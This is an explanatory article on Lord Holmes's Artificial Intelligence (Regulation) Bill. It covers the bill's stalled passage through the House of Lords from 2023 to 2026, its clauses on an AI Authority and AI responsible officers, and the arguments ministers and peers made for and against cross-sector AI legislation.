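# Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill

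## The bill's passage through the House of Lords, 2023 to 2026

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is a proposed UK law that would create a public body, the AI Authority, to coordinate existing regulators' work on artificial intelligence (AI). It would also require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to have an AI responsible officer. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, introduced the bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025. The Lords passed it once, in May 2024, but the elected House of Commons never debated it, and it has not become law.

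Holmes is a life peer, which means his seat does not pass to an heir. When he introduced the bill he was on the Lords Science and Technology Committee, according to IAPP's *Proposed UK AI Regulation Bill receives second reading in House of Lords*, an article from a professional body for privacy specialists. By June 2026 he was on the Communications and Digital Committee. Peers must declare relevant interests when they speak, and his have changed since the bill was introduced. He was an adviser to Boston Limited, a supplier of computer hardware, according to Hansard's *1st reading* (2023), part of the official record of debates. In March 2025 he named the recruitment company Socially Recruited, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). By the summer of 2026 he was advising the Crown Estate, the technology company Endava and the law firm Simmons & Simmons,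 according to Hansard's *AI Regulation Bill*. The companies among these would have duties under the bill if they use AI.

### How a private member's bill becomes law

A private member's bill is a bill introduced by a member of either House who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as a government bill. First reading is the formal introduction, without debate. At second reading, members debate the bill's principles. In committee, they go through the text clause by clause and can amend it. They can amend it again at report stage, and third reading is the last stage in that House. The other House then repeats the process, and both must agree on one text before the monarch gives Royal Assent.

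The House of Lords holds a random ballot at the start of each session to set the order in which peers introduce the first 25 private members' bills. A session is the working period that opens with a King's Speech listing the government's planned bills. To enter the ballot, a peer must submit a complete draft, with every clause and schedule, according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bill (Starting in the House of Lords)*. After the balloted bills have been introduced, any peer can introduce one on any sitting day.

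Private members' bills get through the Lords more easily than the Commons. The Lords has no fixed hours for them but usually considers them on Fridays, and peers do not generally talk them out (speak until the time is gone), according to the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament. The society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022) notes that a bill from the Lords cannot progress in the Commons until an MP adopts it. Under the Commons rule in UK Parliament's *Order ID:264*, the bill gets its first reading on the day an MP tells the clerks that he or she will take charge of it.

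The bill then needs time in the Commons, which sets aside thirteen Fridays a year for private members' bills, about 65 hours in all. On the first seven, priority goes to MPs who placed high in the Commons' own ballot. An unopposed bill can pass without debate, but a handful of opponents can hold up a contested one by using up the time or objecting. The government controls most of the rest of the Commons timetable, so a contested bill realistically needs ministers to find time for it, or at least to stop their own side from blocking it.

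Private members' bills that begin in the Lords rarely become law. Members of both Houses introduced 2,516 private members' bills between 2010 and 2024, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, found that only five of those that began in the Lords became law.

Bills also face a deadline, because unfinished ones fall when the parliamentary session ends, a step called prorogation. This applies even to a bill that has cleared every stage in the Lords. Sponsors must begin again at first reading unless Parliament makes special arrangements, according to AJ Bell's *King's speech with UK government's agenda set for May 13* (2026).

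### The setting in November 2023

The government already had a policy on AI when Holmes entered the ballot, and it was a policy of not legislating yet. Its White Paper of March 2023, a formal statement of policy, set out what the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, later described to MPs as five cross-sectoral principles for existing regulators to apply; her answer is in Hansard's *AI* (2024). The five principles are:

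- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The last of these concerns a person's ability to challenge a decision and have it put right.

Each regulator was to work out what the principles meant in its own field. For example, the financial regulator would consider the fairness of automated lending decisions, and the medicines regulator would consider the safety of diagnostic tools. The government created no new legal duty requiring regulators to do this. Holmes accepted the principles and included all five in his bill, according to SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023). He disagreed with ministers over whether the principles should have the force of law and whether a new body should oversee the regulators applying them.

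Before the bill existed, a House of Lords Library briefing (2023) prepared peers for a July debate on advanced AI, its risks and ways of regulating it, on a motion from the crossbench (non-party) peer Lord Ravensdale. At the start of November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which produced the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by the governments attending. The King's Speech followed within days and contained no proposal for AI legislation. Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2023) noted that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had drawn attention to this absence.

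Holmes's bill came sixth of 25 in the Lords ballot for private members' bills on 9 November 2023, which gave it a slot for introduction on 22 November, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2023* (2023). The bills were drawn by title alone, so its high place was luck and did not reflect how much support it had. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill*, Holmes (2023) wrote that a place in the top 25 gave a bill a good chance of a second reading and, from there, a chance of becoming law that was "slim but still a chance".

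### The first bill, November 2023 to May 2024

The bill had its first reading, a formality, on 22 November 2023. Three weeks later, the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks the powers that every bill would give ministers, reported on the text. No other committee has done so. Its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) called the measure a framework bill that left much of the detail to regulations, the rules that ministers make under an Act. The report warned that ministers would have "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill", including a power to dissolve the AI Authority, and noted that the bill did not define the "relevant regulators" that the Authority was to oversee. The committee holds private members' bills to the same standard as government bills, though it acknowledged that their sponsors lack the departmental officials and professional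 drafters available to ministers.

The bill had its second reading on Friday 22 March 2024, when peers debated its principles and most of them supported it. A committee of the House would normally have examined the text next, but on 24 April Holmes told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment and that no peer had asked to speak in committee. He therefore moved "that the order of commitment be discharged", a motion to cancel the stage, and the House agreed. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) records the exchange. Without a committee stage, there was no report stage either.

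This affects how much weight to give the Lords' approval. At committee stage, a sponsor has to explain what a phrase means, how much a new body would cost, or why a duty should apply to a corner shop using a chatbot as well as to a company that builds one. Holmes never had to answer such questions clause by clause. The Delegated Powers Committee had identified specific weaknesses in December, but no peer tabled an amendment to fix any of them. The only version among the documents in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) is the one Holmes originally introduced.

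UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills in the 2023-24 session* (2024) shows that peers also dropped committee stage in spring 2024 for bills on investment funds, the dismissal and rehiring of workers, and genocide, so the omission was not a sign of special approval for Lord Holmes's bill. It looks like a common way to save effort. Peers who expect a private member's bill to make no progress in the Commons have little reason to spend a Friday perfecting its drafting, and an amendment takes up time that the sponsor may not have.

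Third reading followed on 10 May and lasted thirteen minutes. The House made one change at this stage, a "privilege amendment", which is standard wording declaring that a bill places no charge on public funds. The Lords insert it out of respect for the Commons' control over taxation and spending, and the Commons later remove it. The amendment did not change what the bill would do about AI.

In the short debate recorded in Hansard's *Third Reading* (2024), Lord Leong, speaking for the Labour opposition, supported the bill's principles but said that the purpose, form and extent of regulation would need further debate. A committee could have begun on these questions sixteen days earlier. The minister, Viscount Camrose, said that the government did not support the bill. Peers still passed it without a vote and sent it to the Commons.

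The bill had two weeks left, because Sunak called a general election for 4 July and the session ended on 24 May. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, a page from a parliamentary tracking service, shows that the bill reached third reading in the Lords but no stage in the Commons. Given the Commons rule on bills from the Lords, this means that no MP had formally taken charge of it.

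The election was the immediate cause of the bill's failure, but probably not the decisive one. Holmes's bill still had to pass the Commons, the harder House, and the government opposed it. An ordinary summer and autumn of parliamentary time would not have removed either obstacle. Some private members' bills did pass in the last days before the election. The Paternity Leave (Bereavement) Bill, for example, had its Lords committee stage, third reading and Royal Assent all on 24 May, but it had already passed the Commons.

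### The second bill, March 2025 to April 2026

Labour won the election, and the new Parliament's first session opened in July 2024. The Lords held their ballot on 19 July, and the winners began introducing bills a week later, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2024* (2024). Holmes introduced his second bill on 4 March 2025, evidently by the route open to any peer once the balloted bills have been introduced.

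Whittaker's *AI Regulations for the UK*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reported that the bill was unchanged from November 2023. Holmes had not revised it to address the Delegated Powers Committee's criticisms or to reflect sixteen months of change in the technology and in foreign law. But keeping the wording allowed him to say that the Lords had already approved it.

The second bill never got beyond first reading. Its page, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), contains the text as introduced, the minutes for 4 March 2025 and nothing later. The first bill had its second reading after four months, but the second had still not had one after almost fourteen, when the session closed on 29 April 2026 (Hansard's *Wednesday 29th April 2026*, 2026). The most likely explanation is that it had no ballot place, since a high place had put the 2023 bill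 near the front of the queue. The lack of progress is little evidence that peers had changed their minds, because they never had the chance to debate the bill a second time.

Holmes seems to have shifted his effort before his second bill came to an end. In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, a single page addressed to Parliament and issued on 3 February 2026, Holmes (2026) asked for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill" and called on members to legislate together. He referred readers to the 2023 bill for the full text, although the second bill was still nominally before the House.

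### No third bill by November 2026

The new session opened on 13 May 2026 with another King's Speech that contained no AI bill, as SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) reported. Holmes's backbench bill lapsed when the old session closed, whereas ministers had the government's unfinished Cyber Security and Resilience Bill carried over into the new one.

Without a bill, Lord Holmes turned to other Lords procedures. On 4 June 2026 he led a question for short debate, a timed discussion that ends with a minister's reply and no vote. He used his eight minutes to argue for cross-sector regulation, meaning one set of AI rules for the whole economy, and to call again for AI responsible officers. Most of those who followed had about two minutes each. The minister continued to favour regulating AI mainly at the point of use, through the regulator for each field. Another peer mentioned in passing that a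 separate bill, to give a legal basis to the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had not been drawn in that year's random ballot and so had not reached the floor.

Holmes returned to the subject on 16 July, when another peer asked an oral question on AI legislation. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he referred to his written question of 8 July about the government's international work, then asked whether an AI bill would not close the gaps in accountability that he expected from a sector-by-sector approach. The minister answered that the government would act if it found gaps in the law.

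Lord Holmes had still not brought the bill back by mid-November 2026, and it was missing from *Parliamentary Bills*, UK Parliament's official list. The list had entries for an Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill and an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which had both started in the Commons and were waiting for a second reading.

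## What the bill would create and require

The full text, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, has nine clauses on about five printed pages. Most clauses require a minister to write rules later, so the text sets out what those rules must cover but little of their content. The summary of the 2025 version in Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) supports Whittaker's statement that the bill is unchanged, as it lists the same Authority, training records, consent, warnings and audits.

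### The AI Authority

Clause 1 would require the Secretary of State, the minister responsible, to create the AI Authority, and it lists eleven functions. The Authority would have to ensure that "relevant regulators" take account of AI and align their approaches, and it would look for gaps in their responsibilities. It would also coordinate a review of existing law, such as product safety and consumer protection. It would monitor AI risks across the economy, look out for new trends, and evaluate how well the regulatory framework works. Finally, it would support test schemes, accredit independent AI auditors, educate businesses and the public, and promote compatibility with other countries' rules.

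None of the listed functions would let the Authority license a developer, demand documents, investigate a company, impose a fine or give orders to a regulator. It would have to "ensure" alignment among regulators that have their own statutes and leadership, but the bill gives it no means beyond persuasion. Ministers could add functions by regulations, so an enforcement role might come later, but the bill does not require one.

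Holmes intended a modest body. In the second-reading debate, he denied proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" and compared the body's scope to that of a unit the government was setting up in its technology department. Some of his supporters wanted more. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, praised the bill but called for a "dedicated, unitary, high-expertise and very well-funded UK AI regulator", which it would not create.

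Lord Ranger, also a Conservative, thought even this version overambitious. He said the Authority would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources" to oversee other regulators, monitor risks across the economy and help innovators all at once. Accrediting auditors alone would be a large job, because clause 5 would require every business using AI to admit them. The bill sets no budget for this work, though clause 8 would allow regulations to impose fees.

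Lord Davies of Brixton, a Labour peer, asked what "relevant regulators" meant and called the term "a bit of a catch-all". Holmes conceded that he was allowing the word "relevant" to do "some quite heavy lifting". He said he meant all the economic regulators, plus any regulator in a sector where companies develop, deploy or use AI, but this definition was never added to the bill. It would cover nearly every regulator in the country but leave out fields that have no regulator.

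The search for gaps would matter most in those fields. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, told peers that he had searched the government's AI policy papers for a list of all the regulators and what they regulate, and had not found one. He wanted the gap analysis to survive even if the rest of the bill fell, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024). Gap analysis is probably the function the Authority could perform best with its proposed powers, because it could identify gaps without having the power to close them.

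### The principles and their legal force

Clause 2 contains fourteen principles. The first five come from the government's White Paper. Three more concern businesses, which should be transparent about their AI, test it thoroughly and obey the law. Another five concern AI itself, which should, for example, be "inclusive by design" and meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people. The last is that the burden of a rule should be proportionate to its benefits and the risk involved.

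The Authority "must have regard to" these principles, which legally means it must consider them when it makes decisions. The duty falls on the Authority alone, so a company that concealed its use of AI would go against the transparency principle without breaching clause 2, and existing regulators would have no duty to apply the principles. Viscount Camrose, the minister in the debate, expected the government would eventually have to place a similar duty on regulators, and in that respect his plan went further than Holmes's text. Simmons & Simmons overstate the clause when they describe the Authority as responsible for ensuring that people develop and use AI in line with the principles.

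Baroness Moyo, a Conservative economist who supported the bill, feared that the Authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim and develop a risk-averse culture. She cited two mentions of innovation or opportunity in the text, but there are several more. The Authority would have to help innovators get products to market, clause 3 is devoted to testing new products, and the proportionality principle refers to UK competitiveness. She was right that one of her examples was weak, because clause 1 would have the Authority evaluate how far the regulatory framework supports innovation, which is a smaller task than supporting it.

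### AI responsible officers

Clause 4 would require ministers to make regulations under which "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" has a designated AI officer. It does not exempt small firms or low-risk uses, so a hairdresser with an automated booking assistant would need an officer, as would the company that built the assistant. A government department would not, because it is not a business. This limit affects a case in *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate* (Holmes, 2025), a report supporting the bill, in which a benefit claimant's payments stop after an algorithmic assessment. For that case, Holmes cited only the clause 2 principles and a separate bill on public-sector algorithms from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones.

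The officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI in a way that is "safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory" and that the data it uses in AI is unbiased, "so far as reasonably practicable". Only the duty about data has that qualification. Taken literally, the bill would put an officer in breach of the first duty whenever a system gave a biased result, however careful the officer had been. The bill does not define bias or specify whether the officer or the business would be responsible for a breach.

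Camrose objected that making officers compulsory could quickly become a burden disproportionate to the risk in most uses of AI. He thought it too soon to require them even for the most capable systems. Holmes had already addressed this concern in his opening speech, saying that the officer was a role and not necessarily a person, so a start-up would not need to hire anyone, and that the requirement would be subject to the proportionality principle.

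The first half of that answer works, since nothing in clause 4 prevents an owner from taking on the role. The second half has little support in the text. The Authority must consider the principle of proportionality, but the Secretary of State would write the regulations on officers, and clause 2 places no duty on the Secretary of State. Clause 4 leaves no obvious room for exemptions, because the regulations must cover "any business", whereas clause 5 expressly allows different rules for different cases.

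The reporting duty is much narrower. Clause 4 would amend section 414C(7)(b) of the *Companies Act 2006*, which governs the strategic report, the directors' annual account of the business to shareholders. The report would have to cover the company's use of AI and the name and activities of its AI officer. Subsection (7) applies only to quoted companies, broadly those with shares listed on a major stock exchange, although Holmes described the requirements as "well understood by any business". Private companies of any size would not have to report under it, and British subsidiaries of foreign technology groups normally would not either.

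Even quoted companies need to give this information only "to the extent necessary" for an understanding of the business. The last sentence of the subsection requires a company to state which of the three existing kinds of information it has left out (environmental matters, employees, and social and human rights issues). The bill would add AI as a fourth kind without amending that sentence, so a company could leave out AI without having to say so.

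Still, this is the only duty in the bill that already carries a penalty. According to Clifford Chance's *Companies need to get ready as more mandatory reporting requirements* (2017), a director commits an offence, punishable by a fine, if they knowingly or recklessly approve a strategic report that breaks the rules and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

### Training data, labels and audits

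Clause 5 would require ministers to make regulations imposing four sets of obligations. The drafting is faulty because it lists the duties of suppliers and of businesses using AI among the things that "any person involved in training AI must" do, which makes the sentence ungrammatical. The intended meaning is clear enough, and a committee stage would probably have corrected the wording.

Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used. They would also have to assure the Authority that they had informed consent and had complied with copyright law. The bill gives artists and authors no right to see the record. Lord Freyberg, a crossbench peer with a background in the visual arts, welcomed the consent rule but said that artists would have liked a specific clause on payment. No clause requires anyone to pay creative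 workers, though Holmes told the House that they wanted a "consented, negotiated, paid-for" arrangement and that the bill would bring change.

The consent rule is also weaker than it first appears, because clause 5 would let ministers choose between express consent, where owners opt in, and implied consent, where their material is available unless they opt out. The bill would therefore allow an opt-out system, although Holmes's 2025 report set out creators' objections to one on which the government was then consulting. They said it would be very time-consuming and technically difficult, perhaps impossible.

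Suppliers of any product or service involving AI would have to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels, and a chance to give or withhold consent in advance. Ranger urged the House not to begin with health warnings, which he thought would hinder working with industry to build trust. Camrose objected that labelling and identification technology was at an early stage and that no method had proved feasible at scale.

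His point applies to marking AI output, such as with a label that stays with an image when people copy it. It applies much less to telling customers that a service uses AI, which a sentence on a website can do. Ranger's objection is harder to answer. The clause does not distinguish between a spelling checker and a diagnostic tool, and customers who see health warnings on everything will soon stop reading them.

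Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would have to let auditors accredited by the Authority examine its processes and systems. The bill does not specify when an audit would take place, who would pay, or whether the business would have to publish the findings or act on them.

### Sandboxes, public engagement and the definition of AI

Clause 3 would require the Authority to work with regulators on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products on real customers on a small scale and under supervision. Holmes took the idea from a 2016 scheme for financial technology, and the definition still fits finance best. It covers "authorised firms", firms that need authorisation, and technology firms that work with companies doing "regulated activities". A developer would apparently be excluded if neither its product nor its clients' work needed authorisation. The clause also gives regulators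 no power to relax a rule during a test. In June 2026 a minister told peers that the government's own regulating for growth bill would create sandbox powers across the economy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

Clause 6 would require the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to consult the public on how to do it. Holmes called this "probably the most important clause in the Bill", because he saw no other route to public trust. He cited Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies as a model. The clause would not require the Authority or ministers to act on what the public said.

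Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables people to program or train a device or software to do three things in pursuit of an objective: perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. The definition expressly includes generative AI, which produces text and other content. Holmes said he had drawn the definition "deliberately broadly" and invited debate on it. Its breadth is a drawback because the duties in clauses 4 and 5 depend on this definition and have no other threshold for size or risk.

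### What would wait for regulations

The Act would come into force across the United Kingdom on the day it passed, but it would change very little at first. Only the reporting duty would bind companies immediately, and quoted companies would have no officer to name in their reports until ministers made regulations on officers.

| Provision | Effect on the first day | Parliament's control over regulations |
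|---|---|---|
| AI Authority (clause 1) | None until ministers create it | Both Houses must approve |
| Principles (clause 2) | None until the Authority exists | Both Houses must approve changes |
| Sandboxes (clause 3) | None until the Authority exists | Either House can annul changes to the definition |
| AI officers (clause 4) | None | Either House can annul |
| Reporting by quoted companies (clause 4) | In force | Either House can annul changes |
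| Training records, consent, labels and audits (clause 5) | None | Either House can annul |
| Public engagement (clause 6) | None until the Authority exists | No regulations needed |
| Offences, fees and fines (clause 8) | None | Both Houses must approve |

The bill requires ministers to make the regulations on the Authority and on officers, and those under clause 5, but sets no deadline. An unsympathetic government could take years to make them, though a court might find the delay unlawful. The government could also create the Authority and later dissolve it.

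The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee had objected to that power and to the powers to rewrite clauses 1 to 3. The powers over the Authority and the principles are less dangerous than the rest, because ministers would have to consult and then win a vote in each House. Regulations on AI officers, which would affect far more people, would need no vote unless they included fees or penalties.

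The committee did not comment on clause 8, which may be the widest power in the bill. The clause would let regulations "create offences and require payment of fees, penalties and fines", with no limit on the type of offence or the size of the fine. Holmes said this would give the bill teeth, but the clause permits penalties without requiring them, so ministers could make all the regulations the bill requires without including any penalties. The bill would require ministers to lay regulations before the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly but would not require a vote, although Holmes told peers that regulations would have to go through those bodies.

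Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbench peer and former Lord Chief Justice, argued that complexity was making regulation unworkable and praised the bill for its simplicity and reliance on principles. His argument is a fair defence of clause 2, but it is less convincing for the provisions on officers and audits. To know how to comply with those, a business would need detail that the bill leaves out.

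### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a graduate applies for a job at a quoted retailer that uses a shortlisting tool bought from a software developer. The tool gives her a low score, and nobody reads her application. Holmes raised this kind of case when he asked the House where a person could go after an unfair shortlisting decision. He argued in his 2025 report that clauses 1, 2 and 4 could help.

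If all the regulations were in place, the retailer would need an AI officer with a duty to ensure that it used the tool without bias. It would have to admit accredited auditors, and its strategic report might have to mention the tool. The developer would also need an AI officer and have to admit auditors. If it had trained the tool on old job applications, it would have to give the Authority a record of that data and an assurance that the applicants had consented, though not opting out would count as consent. It would also have to give the retailer a label and a health warning.

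But the developer's customer is the retailer. The applicant has bought nothing from either company, so the labelling duty would probably not cover her. She might never learn that software had rejected her. The principle that businesses should be transparent about AI would not help, because it binds only the Authority. The bill gives her no right to an explanation, human review or compensation. Its principles include "contestability and redress", but hearing complaints is not one of the Authority's functions.

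She would be left with existing law. Holmes noted that discrimination claims over recruitment tools have to go through the Equality Act 2010. The Act could help someone rejected by a tool like the one Amazon dropped in 2018, which marked down CVs that mentioned "women's" activities. It offers nothing to a candidate whom a tool scores badly for an arbitrary reason unrelated to a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Holmes still counted the lack of redress among the main failings of government policy in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (2026), his one-page appeal to Parliament.

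The bill could help later applicants if an officer or auditor found a fault and the companies corrected it. The Authority might also report that no regulator is responsible for recruitment software. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted avenues of redress for individuals and a single regulator with the "teeth" to enforce the rules (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026), but Holmes's bill provides neither.

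### A frontier AI developer

A company about to release a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time, would have much the same duties as the developer of the shortlisting tool. It would have to appoint an officer, provide training records, labels and assurances about consent, and give auditors access. The bill has no capability threshold, so a model's ability to help someone attack computer networks, for instance, would not trigger extra duties.

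The bill would not require the state to test the model before its release. The principles include thorough and transparent testing, but only the Authority must have regard to them. An accredited auditor might examine the company's safety work, but the bill would not require this before release, and neither the auditor nor the Authority could stop a launch. The company would not have to tell the government about a dangerous capability or report a serious incident.

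In the debate, Fairfax quoted a statement by leading Western and Chinese AI scientists calling for governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. He then praised the bill without pointing out that it contains no such register.

The bill is also unclear about whether its training duties, which apply to "any person", cover a company that trains a model in California and sells access to it in Britain. The government addressed that question in October 2026, when it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

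Lord Holmes told peers that the Bletchley summit had understandably concentrated on safety, but that Parliament now needed to deal with the AI already affecting people's lives, often without their knowledge.

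## The case for legislating and why governments declined

Lord Holmes has made much the same argument for legislation since he introduced the bill. In steps, it runs:

1. AI already harms people in Britain.
2. Some of this harm occurs in fields with no competent regulator, meaning none with the legal power to deal with it.
3. The government's principles for AI are voluntary, so nobody has to follow them.
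4. Well-made regulation helps innovation.
5. Parliament should therefore pass a cross-sector law now.

Ministers mostly resisted the last step of Holmes's argument, from the four premises to passing a single law now. A government could accept all four premises and still prefer to fill each gap with a separate law, so Holmes also has to show that one law would work better than several and that waiting would do more harm than acting.

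### AI already harms people

Holmes presents his evidence most fully in his 2025 report, *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, which describes eight people affected by AI, including a voter, a fraud victim and a headteacher. He calls them archetypes "drawn from real situations", so how well they support his case depends on the research he cites alongside each one.

The strongest of the main cases is the benefit claimant who cannot find out why her payments stopped. Holmes cites the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. He also quotes the Department for Work and Pensions, which admitted that its ability to test for unfair effects was limited. It had tested only for age, gender and pregnancy. This is good evidence of a faulty system operating on a large scale, but weaker evidence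 of the harm in her case, because a wrong flag led to a needless investigation and did not necessarily stop payments.

The job seeker is a recent graduate who suspects that shortlisting software is rejecting her. Holmes cites a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which found excessive collection of personal data, poor transparency and potential bias in recruitment tools. His only confirmed example of a biased tool is the one Amazon dropped in 2018. The harm is plausible, but the case does not show how common it is. Applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, which is part of Holmes's complaint and one reason evidence is scarce.

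The transplant patient is a much weaker example. Since 2018 a national scheme has offered most livers from brain-dead donors according to a score that combines a patient's need with the predicted benefit of a transplant. The score counts only five years of survival because its designers lacked longer follow-up data. Holmes argues that the score puts a young woman at a disadvantage. This complaint about fairness is serious, but it concerns a choice people made in designing a statistical formula, and it would arise even if a clerk did the sums by hand. Holmes also acknowledges early evidence that the scheme is reducing deaths on the waiting list and increasing the years of life gained, as intended.

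In March 2024, Lord Holmes gave the threat to elections as one of three main reasons to legislate, but the research he cites in his voter case a year later undercuts that argument. It found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled misinformation in the UK and concluded that AI had not meaningfully affected election results, though there were signs of damage to public trust.

The benefits case is enough to support the first premise, and ministers did not dispute it. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative minister, preferred to address specific harms with specific laws. According to Hansard, he pointed at third reading to a new offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent.

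### Fields with no competent regulator

Recruitment is Holmes's main example of a gap in regulation. Lord Clement-Jones told peers in 2024 that the private sector had no effective regulator for the workplace. Discrimination law does cover recruitment, and the ICO can act on the misuse of applicants' data, but no body is responsible for whether a shortlisting tool judges people sensibly.

Most of the other cases are in fields that a regulator or public body already oversees. In the fraud case, Holmes notes that the payments regulator had already made banks share the cost of reimbursing people tricked into sending money to criminals. An existing regulator had dealt with a problem in its own field, as the government intends. Public bodies are responsible for benefits and transplants, so the difficulty there is holding them to account.

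Few of Holmes's cases support the second premise, but ministers answered it badly. In the June 2026 debate (Hansard, 2026), he asked Baroness Lloyd, the Labour minister, what happens in "a domain with no competent regulator" and how the government would keep its approach consistent. She answered only the question about consistency, which she said was not always the most important aim. She added that "the regulator, for whichever market we are talking about", was well placed to apply its own duties to AI. Her answer assumed that every market has a regulator, which Holmes had questioned.

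Lloyd could have given a better answer by repeating what she had said minutes earlier, that Britain already regulated AI through the Online Safety Act and data protection law, in some areas across sectors. Data protection rules apply wherever an organisation handles personal data, so they cover part of the recruitment problem. But she would then have conceded that some problems with AI need cross-sector rules.

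The government's letters to regulators could not fill the gap either, because a letter cannot help in a field that has no regulator. In January 2026 ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. The template for those letters, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation* (Kendall and Kyle, 2026), began with the government's priority of economic growth. Lloyd's department promised in July to keep looking for gaps, whereas Holmes's bill would make this a legal duty of a named body.

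### Voluntary principles

Camrose defended voluntary principles as a temporary arrangement. At second reading, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, he said that a "non-statutory central function", a coordinating team inside his department, should come first. He expected to place a legal duty on regulators after an initial period without one. Meanwhile, the government was spending £10 million on regulators' AI skills and had asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April.

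This concedes much of Holmes's third premise and leaves a dispute about the order of events. The Bishop of Worcester thought the AI Authority would simply make compulsory the structure the government was already building. Lord Young of Cookham saw a choice between Holmes's top-down approach and the government's bottom-up one, and expected the two to converge.

The White Paper's principles were voluntary for regulators, but companies still had to comply with those regulators, whose existing powers covered AI within their fields. Camrose made a fair point that regulators could act at once. The Conservatives lost office that July without imposing the duty he expected, and Lord Harper, a former member of their government, was still asking for such a duty in June 2026.

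### Regulation and innovation

To show that regulation can help innovation, Holmes pointed to the financial technology sandbox, which more than 50 jurisdictions had copied. He later credited regulation with enabling the telecoms industry to grow. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, cited evidence from the drug company Merck that life sciences do well in countries with strong regulation. These examples show that regulation and growth are compatible, but they are weak evidence of what this bill would do. Holmes also quoted a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that figure does not measure what regulation would add.

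Lloyd agreed that regulation and growth were "not a trade-off". The objections came from Conservative backbenchers. Lord Young of Acton argued that more red tape would favour established companies, which can afford compliance departments, over small challengers. Baroness Stowell, then chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, feared in 2024 that extensive rules would entrench the market power of big technology firms. Their worry applies quite well to Holmes's bill, because it does not exempt small businesses.

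Young also argued that companies had a commercial reason to take safety seriously, citing Anthropic, an American developer that had given the AI Security Institute access to its Mythos model for a safety evaluation. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, drew the opposite conclusion from Mythos. He argued that Anthropic had chosen not to release a dangerous model to the public, but a company more driven by profit might release one. Watson's argument is stronger, because a law of this kind is meant mainly for companies that would not take such precautions voluntarily.

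Lord Markham, a former Conservative health minister, was concerned about national power. He called AI "a winner-takes-all world" and feared that Britain would fall behind unless every country and terrorist group accepted the same restrictions. This is an argument against slowing the development of AI, and it has little bearing on whether a British retailer should have an AI officer.

### One law, and why now

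Camrose objected mainly to the timing. He said that legislating too soon "could easily result in measures that are ineffective against the risks", or in rules that were disproportionate or soon out of date. Holmes asked what anyone would know in 12 months that they did not know already. Camrose was waiting for the regulators' plans, a review of their powers, and expert advice on possible binding rules for the most capable models.

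The objection that rules would become outdated is weaker against this bill than against a detailed statute such as the European Union's AI Act, which Holmes said ran to 892 pages, because ministers could update most of his scheme by regulations. But that flexibility undercuts the clarity and certainty that Holmes promised businesses. He also warned that, without a British law, companies looking for a "life raft" would follow the EU's.

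Lloyd objected to having a single law at all. She argued that AI is a general-purpose technology and that each regulator knows the risks, consumers and competitors in its own sector. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd had said in the same debate that bias, confidentiality and transparency raised the same issues in legal services as elsewhere, and called for one set of principles with adjustments for each sector. The two views are compatible. Lloyd's argument is a good reason not to have one regulator decide everything, but a much weaker reason not to give all regulators a common set of legal principles.

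Holmes has accused both governments of "wait and see", but the phrase describes Camrose's position better than Lloyd's. Camrose accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, and his objection would no longer apply once the government understood the risks. Lloyd argued that AI is best regulated where people use it. If she is right, learning more about the technology might never lead to a cross-sector law.

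Several peers opposed a central body for reasons of their own:

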